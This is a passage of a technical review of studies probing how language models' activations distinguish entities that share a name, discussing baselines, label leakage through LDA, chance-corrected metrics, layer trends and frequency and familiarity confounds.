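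Computing each centroid without the mention being scored would remove this advantage, and random vectors would no longer beat chance in any number of dimensions. Sakata's team instead reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions. That works well when all 7,877 entities are candidates, but a small advantage matters more when there are only a few. When they group the data by name for their ambiguity analysis, random vectors score about 0.67 even in 20 dimensions.

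### A reduction that uses the answers

To get from 4,096 dimensions to 20, Sakata and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA). As *Random Forest Kernel for High-Dimension Low Sample Size Classification* (2023) explains, LDA looks for a projection that separates the classes as much as possible while keeping the members of each class close together. For a direction w, this means making

(wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w)

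as large as possible, where S_B describes how the entities' centroids spread out and S_W describes how mentions spread around their own centroid. LDA finds the best direction, then the next best, and so on.

Llama-2 7B scored 0.51 with five of these directions, 0.80 with ten and 0.91 with twenty. Further directions added little, and the score never rose above 0.96. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the model stores information about entities compactly.

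However, LDA needs the entity labels to find its directions. The team describes a training and test split for the linear probe but none for LDA, so they apparently fitted LDA on the same mentions they then scored. The probe's test set doesn't solve this, because LDA had already reduced the activations the probe received. If LDA used the test mentions' labels, those activations contained information about the right answers before the split.

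*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of reuse circular analysis, or "double dipping". It can produce groups where none exist. In *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (2020), Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues tested a related method that also uses labels to reduce dimensions. They gave random points random labels, and the method separated the two groups perfectly once there were at least twice as many dimensions as points. On points held out from the fitting, its error rate was between 48% and 53%, no better than chance. In *Applying univariate vs. multivariate statistics to investigate therapeutic efficacy in (pre)clinical trials*, LDA itself falsely separated treated from untreated groups in 387 of 1,000 simulated experiments where the treatment had no effect. Principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, did so in none.

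Both studies had far less data than Sakata and colleagues, who had about 40 mentions for each of Llama-2 7B's 4,096 dimensions. The experiments by Ruiz-Perez and colleagues never had more than two points per dimension. It is also hard to separate 7,877 entities by luck with only 20 directions, so overfitting probably isn't the main reason for the score of 0.91. Overfitting is a greater risk for the ambiguity scores, because a mention of a shared name has only a few wrong centroids nearby and a small bias towards the right one can change the result. The ambiguous names also have only 30,082 sentences between them, or about seven per dimension, which would add to the risk if the team fitted LDA separately on that part of the data.

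The random baseline doesn't measure this bias, because Sakata and colleagues generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions, so LDA could not pick up accidental patterns in them. A fair comparison would apply LDA to random vectors of 4,096 numbers. Better still, researchers could fit LDA and compute the centroids on one part of the mentions, then score the rest. They could also repeat the whole procedure, including the LDA step, with the labels shuffled within each name.

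Another option is to reduce the dimensions without using labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares probes on full activations with probes on activations compressed to 64 numbers by a random matrix. The paper describes this as a test of compression, not a chance baseline, because the compressed activations still contain some of the original information. For names, such a projection would probably score lower than LDA because it would keep random directions instead of the most useful ones, but its score could not come from fitting the directions to the labels.

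### Floors that move with ambiguity

Even with held-out data, accuracy scores for different names aren't directly comparable, because always guessing the dominant referent is right 94% of the time for "Ohio" but only 51% for "Oxford". Suppose a model's activations reveal the referent in exactly half of the mentions of each name, and a classifier guesses the dominant referent for the rest. The classifier will be right 97% of the time for "Ohio" and 75% for "Oxford". Its accuracy is 22 points lower for the more ambiguous name, although the activations are equally informative about both.

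Purity has a similar problem when researchers score each name separately. It cannot fall below the dominant referent's share of the mentions, because the most common entity in each cluster has at least as many mentions there as the dominant referent does. The lowest possible purity is therefore 0.94 for "Ohio" and 0.51 for "Oxford". Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, reaching 1 if every mention has its own, so *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends it only for comparing clusterings with the same number of clusters. The nearest-centroid method creates one cluster per candidate, so "Oxford" has four and "Ohio" has two.

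The simplest correction is to measure the gain over the majority guess. If A is the accuracy and p is the dominant referent's share, the gain is

(A − p) / (1 − p)

The gain is 0 for a classifier no better than always guessing the dominant referent, and 1 for a perfect one. In the example above it is 0.5 for both names, as it should be. But it is unstable for names that rarely refer to anything else. "Ohio" has only 12 mentions that don't refer to the state, so one more error lowers the gain by about 0.08, compared with 0.04 for "Oxford".

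The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of mentions. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs that the clusters and the true labels treat in the same way, either as the same entity or as different ones. Even unrelated groupings agree on some pairs, so *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) gives the corrected form as

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI])

where E[RI] is the agreement expected by chance. In the example with twenty mentions of "Georgia", 139 of the 190 possible pairs agree, so RI is 0.73. About 0.50 is expected by chance, which gives an ARI of 0.46. The F1 for the same result was 0.85.

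Sakata and colleagues also computed the ARI and found broadly the same ranking of models. They left it out of their main results because they consider it less suitable for analysing individual entities. The ARI corrects only for the agreement expected from shuffling mentions between clusters of fixed sizes, so vectors that carry no information about identity can still score well. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have an ARI close to 1, because nearly all of them are nearest to the right centroid.

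Researchers can also measure how much information a probe gains about the referent. This requires a probe that gives a probability to each candidate. Before the probe sees the activation, uncertainty about the referent is the entropy H of the name. Afterwards, the average of −log q measures what remains, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the right candidate. The information gained is

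G = H − average(−log q)

A low-entropy name such as "Ohio" offers much less to gain than "Oxford", so comparisons between names should use G/H. The table shows all these measures for the classifier that identifies half the mentions. For the last row, the classifier gives the right referent a probability of 1 when the activation reveals it, and otherwise gives each candidate a probability equal to its overall share.

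| | "Ohio" | "Oxford" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 94% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 75% |
| Gain over majority guess | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.63 | about 0.36 |
| Information gained | 0.11 of 0.22 nats | 0.60 of 1.20 nats |

The gain over the majority guess and the share of information gained are the same for both names, but the ARI is much lower for "Oxford", so correcting for chance evidently doesn't make a score independent of how a name's uses are divided. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) recommends the ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information when they are unequal and some are small. Adjusted mutual information applies a similar correction to the information that the clusters share with the labels. Most ambiguous names are probably closer to the second case. However,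 *FastAMI* (2023) notes that adjusted mutual information favours larger numbers of clusters when researchers compare several clusterings with one fixed set of labels.

The information gained, G, depends on which candidate the probe ranks first and on whether its probabilities are realistic. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a probe on one vision-language model answered 66% of four-option questions correctly, against 25% for chance. But uncertainty was slightly higher with the probe (1.307 nats) than before it (1.267 nats), so by this measure the probe gained nothing. G is therefore a lower bound on how much information the activation contains about the referent. A positive G on held-out mentions is evidence that the activation contains such information, but a G of zero may only mean that the probe gives poor probabilities.

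### Rare entities and long lists of candidates

The number of mentions per entity also affects the score. When an entity has five mentions, the minimum in this dataset, the mention being scored makes up one-fifth of its centroid. For two entities whose mentions are random vectors in 20 dimensions, nearest-centroid accuracy should be roughly 93% with five mentions each, 76% with twenty and 62% with a hundred. An uninformative method ought to score 50% in all three cases.

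This inflation could hide a real effect of ambiguity. Oxford, Mississippi, has only six mentions in the data, while the state of Ohio has 198. If ambiguous names tend to have fewer mentions per candidate, the inflation raises their scores more. Scoring held-out mentions instead would make rare entities score too low, because a centroid from four or five examples is a poor estimate of where an entity's mentions usually lie. A fair comparison needs held-out mentions and the same number of training examples for each candidate.

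Adding candidates lowers accuracy even if no two entities become harder to tell apart. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, worked out how much. For each test example, let U be the probability that the right class scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With k classes, the right one has to beat k − 1 others, so the expected accuracy is

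Aₖ = E[Uᵏ⁻¹]

If U is 0.9 for every mention, accuracy is 90% with two candidates, 73% with four and 48% with eight. Accuracy falls less if the difficulty is concentrated in some mentions. If U is 1 for half the mentions and 0.8 for the other half, accuracy is still 90% with two candidates, but 76% with four and 60% with eight.

The formula assumes that the classes are a random sample from a larger population, which is not quite true of names. The candidates for "Oxford" include a city and the university in it, which are probably much harder to separate than two entities chosen at random. The formula also requires that each class's score not depend on the other classes. Nearest-centroid classification meets this condition if it measures distances in the original activation space, but a linear probe trained on all the entities together does not.

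Zheng and colleagues also describe how to estimate accuracy for a smaller number of classes by averaging over all subsets of that size. For names, this means testing each pair of candidates separately, such as Oxford, England against Oxford, Mississippi, and averaging the results. If the two candidates in each pair have equal numbers of held-out mentions, chance is 50% for every name, however many candidates it has.

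## How readable identity is when several entities share a name

Sakata and colleagues tested how well five open models separate entities that share a name: GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Only 602 of the 24,289 names in the filtered ZELDA data (about 2.5%) have more than one referent, but they occur in 30,082 of the 164,516 sentences (18%). These ambiguous names refer to 1,386 entities. On average, an ambiguous name appears in about 50 sentences and has at least 2.3 possible referents.

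### An average over ambiguity

The team averaged F1 over names with similar entropy. Their main result is the area under the curve of F1 against ambiguity, which they call "AUC". It differs from the AUC commonly used to evaluate classifiers, where guessing scores 0.5, and has a different chance level.

If the ambiguity axis runs from 0 to 1, the area is the average F1 across all levels of ambiguity. This assumes that the team rescaled the axis, because entropy in nats can exceed 1, as it does for "Oxford". The average gives equal weight to equal stretches of the axis, so a few very ambiguous names can count as much as hundreds of mildly ambiguous ones.

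The AUC therefore measures how well a model does on ambiguous names overall, not whether it does worse as ambiguity increases. The AUC is 0.88 if F1 is 0.88 at every level of ambiguity, but also if F1 falls in a straight line from 1.00 for the least ambiguous names to 0.76 for the most ambiguous. Sakata and colleagues plot the curves but don't give their slopes or values. They mention no fall in F1 for more ambiguous names, though they do mention one for entities whose names have very different spellings. This is weak evidence that any fall is small.

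The AUC limits how far F1 could fall if it fell in a straight line. Because F1 can't exceed 1, a straight line with area A can drop by at most 2(1 − A) from one end to the other. That maximum is 0.40 for GPT-2 at its best layer and between 0.22 and 0.25 for the other four models. A curve that stays high and drops only at the end could fall further.

Even a known slope would be hard to interpret, because the chance level also changes with ambiguity. The gap between a model and an uninformative baseline at each level of ambiguity would be more useful.

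### Two baselines with very different scores

The table shows the AUC for each model at the first two layers and at its best layer. The last two columns compare the best layer with two baselines, a fixed random vector for each name (0.375) and a new random vector for each mention (0.666). All vectors have 20 dimensions.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Best layer | Gain over one vector per name | Gain over one vector per mention |
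|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.535 | 0.767 | 0.801 (layer 12) | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.381 | 0.808 | 0.877 (layer 32) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.385 | 0.819 | 0.888 (layer 10) | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.384 | 0.828 | 0.878 (layers 8 and 32) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.381 | 0.826 | 0.886 (layer 13) | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The four larger models differ by 0.011 at their best layers, too little to rank them. Choosing the best of 33 or 41 layers on the same data also raises each score slightly.

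With one fixed vector per name, every mention of "Georgia" has the same representation, so the vector can't distinguish the country from the state. The score is still above zero, probably because all the mentions are assigned to one candidate's cluster, and the ones that refer to that candidate count as correct.

FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, has the same limitation and scores 0.352. But on the full set of 7,877 entities, its F1 is 0.85, equal to GPT-2's. Most names in the full set have only one referent, so recognising the name is usually enough to identify the entity. A high score on the full set is therefore poor evidence that a model uses context, and the ambiguous names are a much better test.

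Random vectors that change with every mention contain even less information than FastText, since they don't identify the name. They still score 0.666, because each mention shifts its own entity's centroid towards itself, and usually only one or two wrong centroids could be closer. In a footnote, Sakata and colleagues acknowledge that the score is spuriously high and call the apparent separation "purely coincidental".

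Llama-2 7B scores 0.50 above the fixed-vector baseline but only 0.21 above the random-vector one. The fixed vectors are the right comparison for showing that spelling alone can't explain the score. But a model's activations for "Georgia" also vary from sentence to sentence for reasons that may be unrelated to which Georgia is meant, and any such variation raises the score through the same pull on the centroid. The gain over the random vectors is therefore the more cautious measure.

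The gain over random vectors is only an approximate measure of what the model encodes. Subtracting the full 0.666 may make it too low, because the pull on the centroid matters less when two entities are far apart. The gain could also be too high if LDA's use of the entity labels raised the models' scores but not those of the random vectors.

### What changes from layer to layer

At layer 0, Llama-2 7B scores 0.381, almost the same as one fixed vector per name, as expected, because its activations at that layer depend only on the token. The score rises to 0.808 after one layer, reaches 0.868 at layer 8, and stays between 0.84 and 0.88 up to the last layer.

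Llama-2 7B's score jumps between layers 0 and 1, but about two-thirds of the increase only brings it up to the level of random vectors. Replacing identical vectors with random ones would by itself raise the score from 0.375 to 0.666. The remaining 0.14 is better evidence that context has added information about which entity the name refers to, and the later layers add at most another 0.07.

The first attention layer receives a separate vector for each token, so it can add some of "Tbilisi" or "Atlanta" to the vector for "Georgia" but cannot draw on an interpretation of the sentence. A score of 0.81 at layer 1 therefore suggests that nearby words are enough for much of the separation. It does not show whether the activations record the place itself or only the topic.

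Sakata and colleagues' plot of "Georgia" illustrates this change, with the country and the state mixed at layer 0 and separate at layer 8. They made it with UMAP, which draws vectors with thousands of numbers as points in two dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours together.

The separation at layer 8 is informative, but UMAP preserves neighbours better than distances, so the gap between the groups doesn't reliably measure how different the activations are. "Georgia" is also a fairly easy case, because texts about the country and texts about the US state tend to use quite different vocabularies. Texts about Oxford the city and texts about the University of Oxford tend to have more vocabulary in common.

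For the full set of entities, F1 was highest about a fifth of the way through the models, and the team concluded that information about identity is present in early layers. For shared names, the early layers don't stand out in the same way. Llama-2 7B scores highest at the last layer, and Llama-3 8B scores as well at layer 32 as at layer 8. In both models and in Mistral 7B, the score drops by 0.03 to 0.04 after an early peak and recovers most or all of that by the end. Sakata and colleagues found that scores for entities with several names drop in late layers, and they suggest that next-word prediction interferes with the separation of entities there. Whatever causes that drop, it doesn't seem to prevent late layers from separating entities with the same name.

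GPT-2 scores 0.535 at layer 0, while the other four models score between 0.381 and 0.385. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it probably comes from how GPT-2 encodes position. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position before the first layer, while the Llama and Mistral models encode position only within attention. "Georgia" as the third token and "Georgia" as the twentieth therefore have different layer-0 activations in GPT-2 but identical ones in the other models. These differences would act partly like random vectors, and 0.535 lies between the scores for identical and random vectors.

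If position does work like random variation, it should help only on tests where random vectors do well. In the published results, random vectors score only 0.003 on the test with entities that have several names, and GPT-2's layer-0 score on that test, 0.377, is within the range of the other models (0.290 to 0.441). A rival explanation is that GPT-2 assigns different tokens to the same name depending on whether a space comes before it, but Llama-3 splits text similarly and scores only 0.384.

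Both checks support the position-vector explanation, but neither is conclusive. Researchers could test it directly by subtracting the position vectors, which are published with the model, from GPT-2's layer-0 activations. The score should then fall to about 0.38. If it does, some of GPT-2's score of 0.80 at later layers may also come from position, because each layer adds to the earlier vector instead of replacing it.

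### Ordinary words with several meanings

Researchers have studied ambiguous words more than ambiguous names, and their results partly match the layer curves. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 on pairs of sentences that use a word in either the same sense or different senses. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), they found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8. Sakata's team found the same peak for the full set of entities in Llama-2 7B.

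In newer models, the separation between meanings also rises, but it then falls. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In all three, the activations for a word's two meanings were most distinct in the middle layers and then became more alike, but the next-word predictions for the two meanings kept diverging and differed most at the end.

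This need not conflict with the high last-layer scores for names, because the two studies measured different things. Scott and colleagues measured how similar whole activations are, so a difference in a few directions barely changes the score if the rest of the vector is the same. LDA finds those directions and discards the rest. Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction between meanings is still present in late layers but is harder to detect with similarity measures. The same could be true of names, in which case comparing whole late activations for the two Georgias would understate how well the model separates them.

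A problem much like that of the random vectors arose in another study of ambiguous words, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025). Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. Ideally each feature has one recognisable meaning. The team trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth.

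Minegishi and colleagues checked whether the same feature had the highest activation in both sentences of each pair. Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, improved from around layer 6 of the model's 12. But an autoencoder that activates features at random reached the maximum specificity, because it gives almost any two sentences different top features. They therefore recommend accuracy or F1, which also depend on whether same-meaning pairs share a top feature.

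This affects the team's conclusion that attention helps to distinguish meanings. They based it on layer 4, where autoencoders trained on the output of attention had higher specificity than those trained on the MLP output or on the running sum. But the attention autoencoders also had a lower F1, so their features may vary more between sentences whether or not the meaning changes. Attention must matter somehow, since nothing else brings context to a word, but this result doesn't show that it separates meanings especially well.

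Names may be harder to disambiguate than ordinary words. "Space" has a limited number of dictionary senses, often from quite different subjects, but any number of people can be called John Smith, and several of them may be politicians. Bruera and Herbelot (2021), in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, provide some evidence on individuals. They split each of 59 novels in half and built a vector for every character from each half. They then tested whether a character's vector from one half was closest to the same character's vector from the other, and did the same for an equal number of frequent common nouns from each novel.

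Every model tested, including BERT, ELMo and Word2Vec, matched common nouns better than characters. For BERT and ELMo, the researchers hid the name or noun before computing the vector, so the match depended on context alone. Characters in one novel tend to talk to the same people and do similar things, so their contexts are similar. Two people with the same name pose the same difficulty when their lives are similar, because the name doesn't distinguish them. However, the experiment didn't include shared names, and its models are older and mostly much smaller than the Llama models.

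No one seems to have replicated the ambiguity experiment on newer open models, and the most recent of the five that Sakata and colleagues tested date from 2024. In an earlier study of BERT, *事前学習済み言語モデルによるエンティティの概念化*, Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues found that about 70% of entities formed clusters completely separate from all others. An entity either meets that criterion or doesn't, so the 70% can't be compared with an average F1 of 0.88.

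### Names with one referent, a dominant one or none

The experiment's main limit is that it has no unambiguous names for comparison, because Sakata and colleagues excluded every name with zero entropy. Their scores can show that models separate entities with the same name better than the baselines do, but not how much easier those entities would be to identify if their names were unique.

The full data can't fill this gap either. Llama-2 7B has an F1 of 0.91 on all 7,877 entities and an AUC of 0.88 on the ambiguous names, but the 0.03 difference doesn't measure the effect of ambiguity, because random vectors score 0.01 on the first test and 0.67 on the second. A fair comparison would match ambiguous and unambiguous names on the number of mentions and on the number and kind of wrong candidates. For instance, researchers could test whether Georgia the country is as easy to separate from Georgia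 the state as it is from Alabama.

An older study, *A WordNet View on Crosslingual Contextualized Language Models* (2023), did compare names with different degrees of ambiguity, but it considered only the type of entity. Tufa, Beinborn and Vossen trained probes to predict whether a name such as "Mercury" referred to a person, a place or an organisation. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that reads a sentence in both directions, so they did not need to repeat the text.

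The paper compares names that nearly always have one type with names that have several. At layer 3, the probe scored 0.94 on the first group and 0.33 on the second. Most of this gap has little to do with context. The probe already scored 0.92 on the single-type names at layer 0, because the name alone reveals the type. For names with several types, a simple method based on word counts scored 0.46, better than the probe at any layer, so the probe's low scores probably reflect a poor probe more than missing information in the model. The paper also prints identical figures for two probes, one trained on each group of names, so it is unclear which probe the figures belong to.

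Tufa and colleagues' other comparison is more informative. They selected 21 ambiguous names that occur in English, Dutch and German, and distinguished balanced names from skewed ones, which have a dominant type. These are the F1 scores for the English sentences:

| | Balanced: place | Balanced: organisation | Balanced: person | Skewed: place | Skewed: organisation | Skewed: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
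| Layer 0 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Layer 3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Layer 12 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Context helps in both groups, but at layer 3 the balanced names score 0.05 to 0.11 lower than the skewed ones. For people and organisations, this gap is about half what it was at layer 0, so context makes up for only part of the ambiguity. The division between the groups is rough. Tufa and colleagues set the threshold for a skewed name at 95%, but they also describe "Tasman" as skewed towards places, although only 13 of its 23 uses refer to places. The skewed place names also have only 77 test sentences.

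For skewed names, the probes scored much higher on common uses than on rare ones, a difference the average does not show. For names that usually refer to an organisation, the layer-3 probe scored 0.93 on organisations, 0.85 on places and 0.75 on people. For names that usually refer to a place, it scored 0.90 on places but only 0.63 on organisations. The layer-0 probe scored no higher than 0.38 on any rare type. Between layers 3 and 12, scores for the rare types fell in five of the six cases, in one case from 0.85 to 0.59.

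Tufa and colleagues conclude that the model's initial vectors reflect the dominant type and that context only partly corrects this. However, the probe's training sentences contained the same names as its test sentences, with similar proportions of each type. Even if the vector for "Chimera" contained nothing about organisations, the probe could learn that "Chimera" usually means an organisation. The bias towards the dominant type could therefore come from the probe, the model or both. Training the probe on equal numbers of examples of each type for every name would remove the probe's contribution.

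## Frequency as a rival explanation

Tufa and colleagues' probes did worse on rare uses of a name than on common ones. Rare uses probably have few examples in a model's training text, so low scores for ambiguous names could have two causes. The model may confuse entities because they share a name, or its training text may contain too little about each of them. If too little text is the cause, an equally obscure entity with a unique name should score just as low.

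### Three counts and how entropy connects them

Three frequencies matter here and can differ widely. F is the number of times a name occurs in a body of text, whatever it refers to. If a share pᵢ of those uses refers to entity i, then pᵢF is the number of times the name refers to that entity. Eᵢ is the number of times the text mentions the entity under any name. For the country Georgia, F includes every "Georgia", pᵢF includes only those that mean the country, and Eᵢ also includes other names for the country, such as "Republic of Georgia" and "Sakartvelo".

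Entropy connects F and pᵢF. For each mention of the name, take the logarithm of the number of times the name has that referent, log(pᵢF), and average over all the mentions. Referent i accounts for a share pᵢ of them, so the average is

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢF) = log F · Σ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ = log F − H

The shares add up to 1, and the last sum is −H, where H is the entropy. Exponentiating the result gives F/e^H, so the typical number of uses per referent is the name's total uses divided by its effective number of referents.

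The table applies this to three invented names.

| | F | Uses per referent | H | log F − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One referent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 6.91 |
| Four equal referents, same F | 1,000 | 250 | 1.39 | 5.52 |
| Four equal referents, same uses per referent | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.39 | 6.91 |

A study therefore cannot vary a name's ambiguity, H, while holding fixed both the name's frequency, F, and the average log frequency of its referents. When H rises, either the name must become more common or its referents must become rarer on average.

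Fixing F at 1,000 tests what happens when more entities share the uses of an equally common name. Any drop in the score then combines the effects of competition between namesakes and of having fewer examples for each. Fixing the uses per referent at 1,000 tests whether an entity is harder to identify because others have the same name, which is closer to what people usually mean by an effect of ambiguity. The name itself is then four times as common, which probably helps the model, since Morand and colleagues could recover frequent names from the last token alone but needed context for rarer ones. A lower score would therefore be hard to attribute to frequency.

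An entity's total number of mentions, Eᵢ, is not fixed by how often the shared name refers to it. Four entities that each have 250 mentions under a shared name could each have another 750 under other names, which would match the total for an entity whose 1,000 mentions all use a unique name. For each of the four, the model would still have only a quarter as many examples of the name referring to the entity.

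The rule applies to an average, so a study of a single referent can partly avoid it. Suppose a name has 1,000 uses, and 500 refer to the entity being studied. The other 500 could all refer to one rival, which gives an entropy of 0.69, or to five rivals with 100 uses each, which gives 1.50. The name and the entity are equally common in both cases. But each of the five rivals is one-fifth as common as the single rival, so a difference in the score could come from the rivals' rarity instead of their number.

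Ambiguity and rarity can go together, as the published counts for "Ohio" and "Oxford" show. "Ohio" has 210 uses, or about 169 per effective referent, while "Oxford" has 51, or about 15. On a log scale, roughly 60% of this elevenfold gap in uses per effective referent comes from frequency (F) and 40% from entropy (H). Sakata and colleagues sorted names by entropy, not frequency, so a difference between their more and less ambiguous names could partly reflect how common the entities are. The counts also come from the test sentences, which are only a rough guide to the models' training text.

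### What frequency does to activations

Frequency seems to have a large effect on a model's activations, which makes it a serious rival explanation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model whose training text is public. For each of two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, it computes one linear map from the activation at the subject's name, in a middle layer, to the final activation from which the model predicts the answer.

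If the map is good, researchers can use it to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues use the term "causality" for the share of these edits that succeed. They compared causality with how often the subject and the answer occurred together in the training data. For OLMo, they reconstructed the training batches, about two trillion tokens for the larger model, and counted every sequence that contained both terms. For GPT-J, they had to count within whole documents, which gives slightly higher counts.

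Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality was above 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. Smaller models may need more co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this.

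Frequency mattered more than the stage of training. Merullo and colleagues examined eight OLMo checkpoints, the earliest after 41 billion tokens, or about 2% of the larger model's training. Relations that had passed the threshold by then usually had good maps without further training. Because a relation's count grows as training continues, this conclusion depends on comparing common and rare relations at the same checkpoint.

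The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they do not show how many training examples a single entity needs. They are also not strict minimums. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the two names occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The linear map's causality was just 44%, so the model could evidently recall facts that the map did not capture well. Similarly, a low probe score for a rare referent may mean that the information is present but hard for a linear probe to read.

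These results are correlations, but *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the frequencies directly. The researchers trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. In ordinary text, a few countries are very common and most are rare. Models trained on such text went through an early phase of choosing whichever country had occurred more often. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally, this phase became much weaker and the models learned to answer correctly sooner.

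Some preference for common countries remained late in training, when models that had learned from ordinary frequencies were still more accurate if the right answer was the more common country. The experiment measured answers, not activations, and each country had its own name. Still, it shows that entity frequency can cause a default preference. For a shared name, that preference would presumably favour the dominant referent.

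### Familiarity without identity

A model's activations also differ depending on whether it can recall any facts about an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this difference in Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. They gave the models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model completed at least two facts about it correctly, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

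They then looked for features that were active at the last token of the name for one group but not the other. The best features separated the two groups for all four kinds of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan". In the 2B model, the separation was strongest from about layer 9 onwards.

These features also affect the model's behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could even make it decline to say where LeBron James was born. It also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which a model normally uses to retrieve facts about an entity.

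In a test on shared names, a familiarity signal could be mistaken for a representation of which person the name refers to. Suppose a model has seen a great deal of text about Michael Jordan the basketball player and almost none about a local politician with the same name. If the familiarity features are more active in sentences about the player, a probe can separate the two men from that difference alone. It would score perfectly even if the activations contained nothing about who the politician is. Ferrando and colleagues compared different names, so it remains open whether the features respond to context when the name stays the same. They may well be active for the politician too, simply because "Michael Jordan" is a familiar string.

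Familiarity could also affect comparisons between names. If unambiguous names tend to belong to better-known entities, the model's activations for those names may be easier to classify because the entities are familiar, and the difference would look like an effect of ambiguity.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows how much a single measure of familiarity can achieve. Brzezinka tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented examples of each. She gave the model a short question about each entity, then used two measures of whether the activity in an MLP layer was concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. One measure sums the squares of the neurons' shares of the activity. Its inverse is an effective number of active neurons, the same idea as the effective number of referents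 of a name.

This number contains almost no information about who or what the entity is, but the better of the two measures still separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. Picking the best layer for each figure raises it somewhat, but when the labels were shuffled and the best layer was picked the same way, scores rarely exceeded 0.70 to 0.74.

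Invented names could stand out because they are odd strings, and this accounts for part of the result. For athletes, the measures separated obscure real people from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should have been about equally unfamiliar with both groups. Comparing famous real names with obscure real names avoids this problem, and the AUROC for that comparison was 0.96 to 1.00.

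Probes trained on one kind of entity also worked on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. A probe trained on athletes that also works on writers can't be relying on facts about particular athletes. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee accurate knowledge. The smallest model answered all five questions correctly for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Yet both models' activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly.

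The length of activation vectors may also signal familiarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that entities mentioned more often in the training text tend to produce longer vectors. If all the activations for a name were longer by the same factor, each mention would keep the same nearest centroid. But if only the dominant referent's activations were longer, length alone would help separate it from the others.

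Researchers can test in two ways whether a probe detects how familiar a referent is rather than which referent it is. They can train the probe to separate the dominant referent of "Ohio" from the rare one, then apply it to "Oxford" without retraining. Success would suggest that the probe detects familiarity, since the identities have changed. They can also score the probe on pairs of referents that are equally common in the test data, such as Oxford, Mississippi, and the Oxford constituency, which have six mentions each. A familiarity signal should be of little use in separating such a pair if the two are also about equally common in the training text.

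### Counting referents instead of strings

All of these checks require counts of referents, but most tools for searching training text count strings. A search for "Georgia" mixes the country with the state and gives F instead of pᵢF. Counting co-occurrences helps somewhat, because a passage with both "Georgia" and "Tbilisi" is probably about the country. This may be one reason Merullo and colleagues found a stronger correlation with co-occurrences than with the frequency of the subject. Chan and colleagues added up the counts for all of a country's names, such as "U.S.A." and "United States". That gives a better estimate of Eᵢ, but it still counts uses of those names for other things.

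Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the entities in English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on the labelled articles. The models never receive the labels, which exist only so that researchers can trace what each model learned from. The labels come from three sources:

- Hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors add by hand, are the most reliable but usually mark only the first mention in an article.
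- An entity linker finds further names and matches them to entities.
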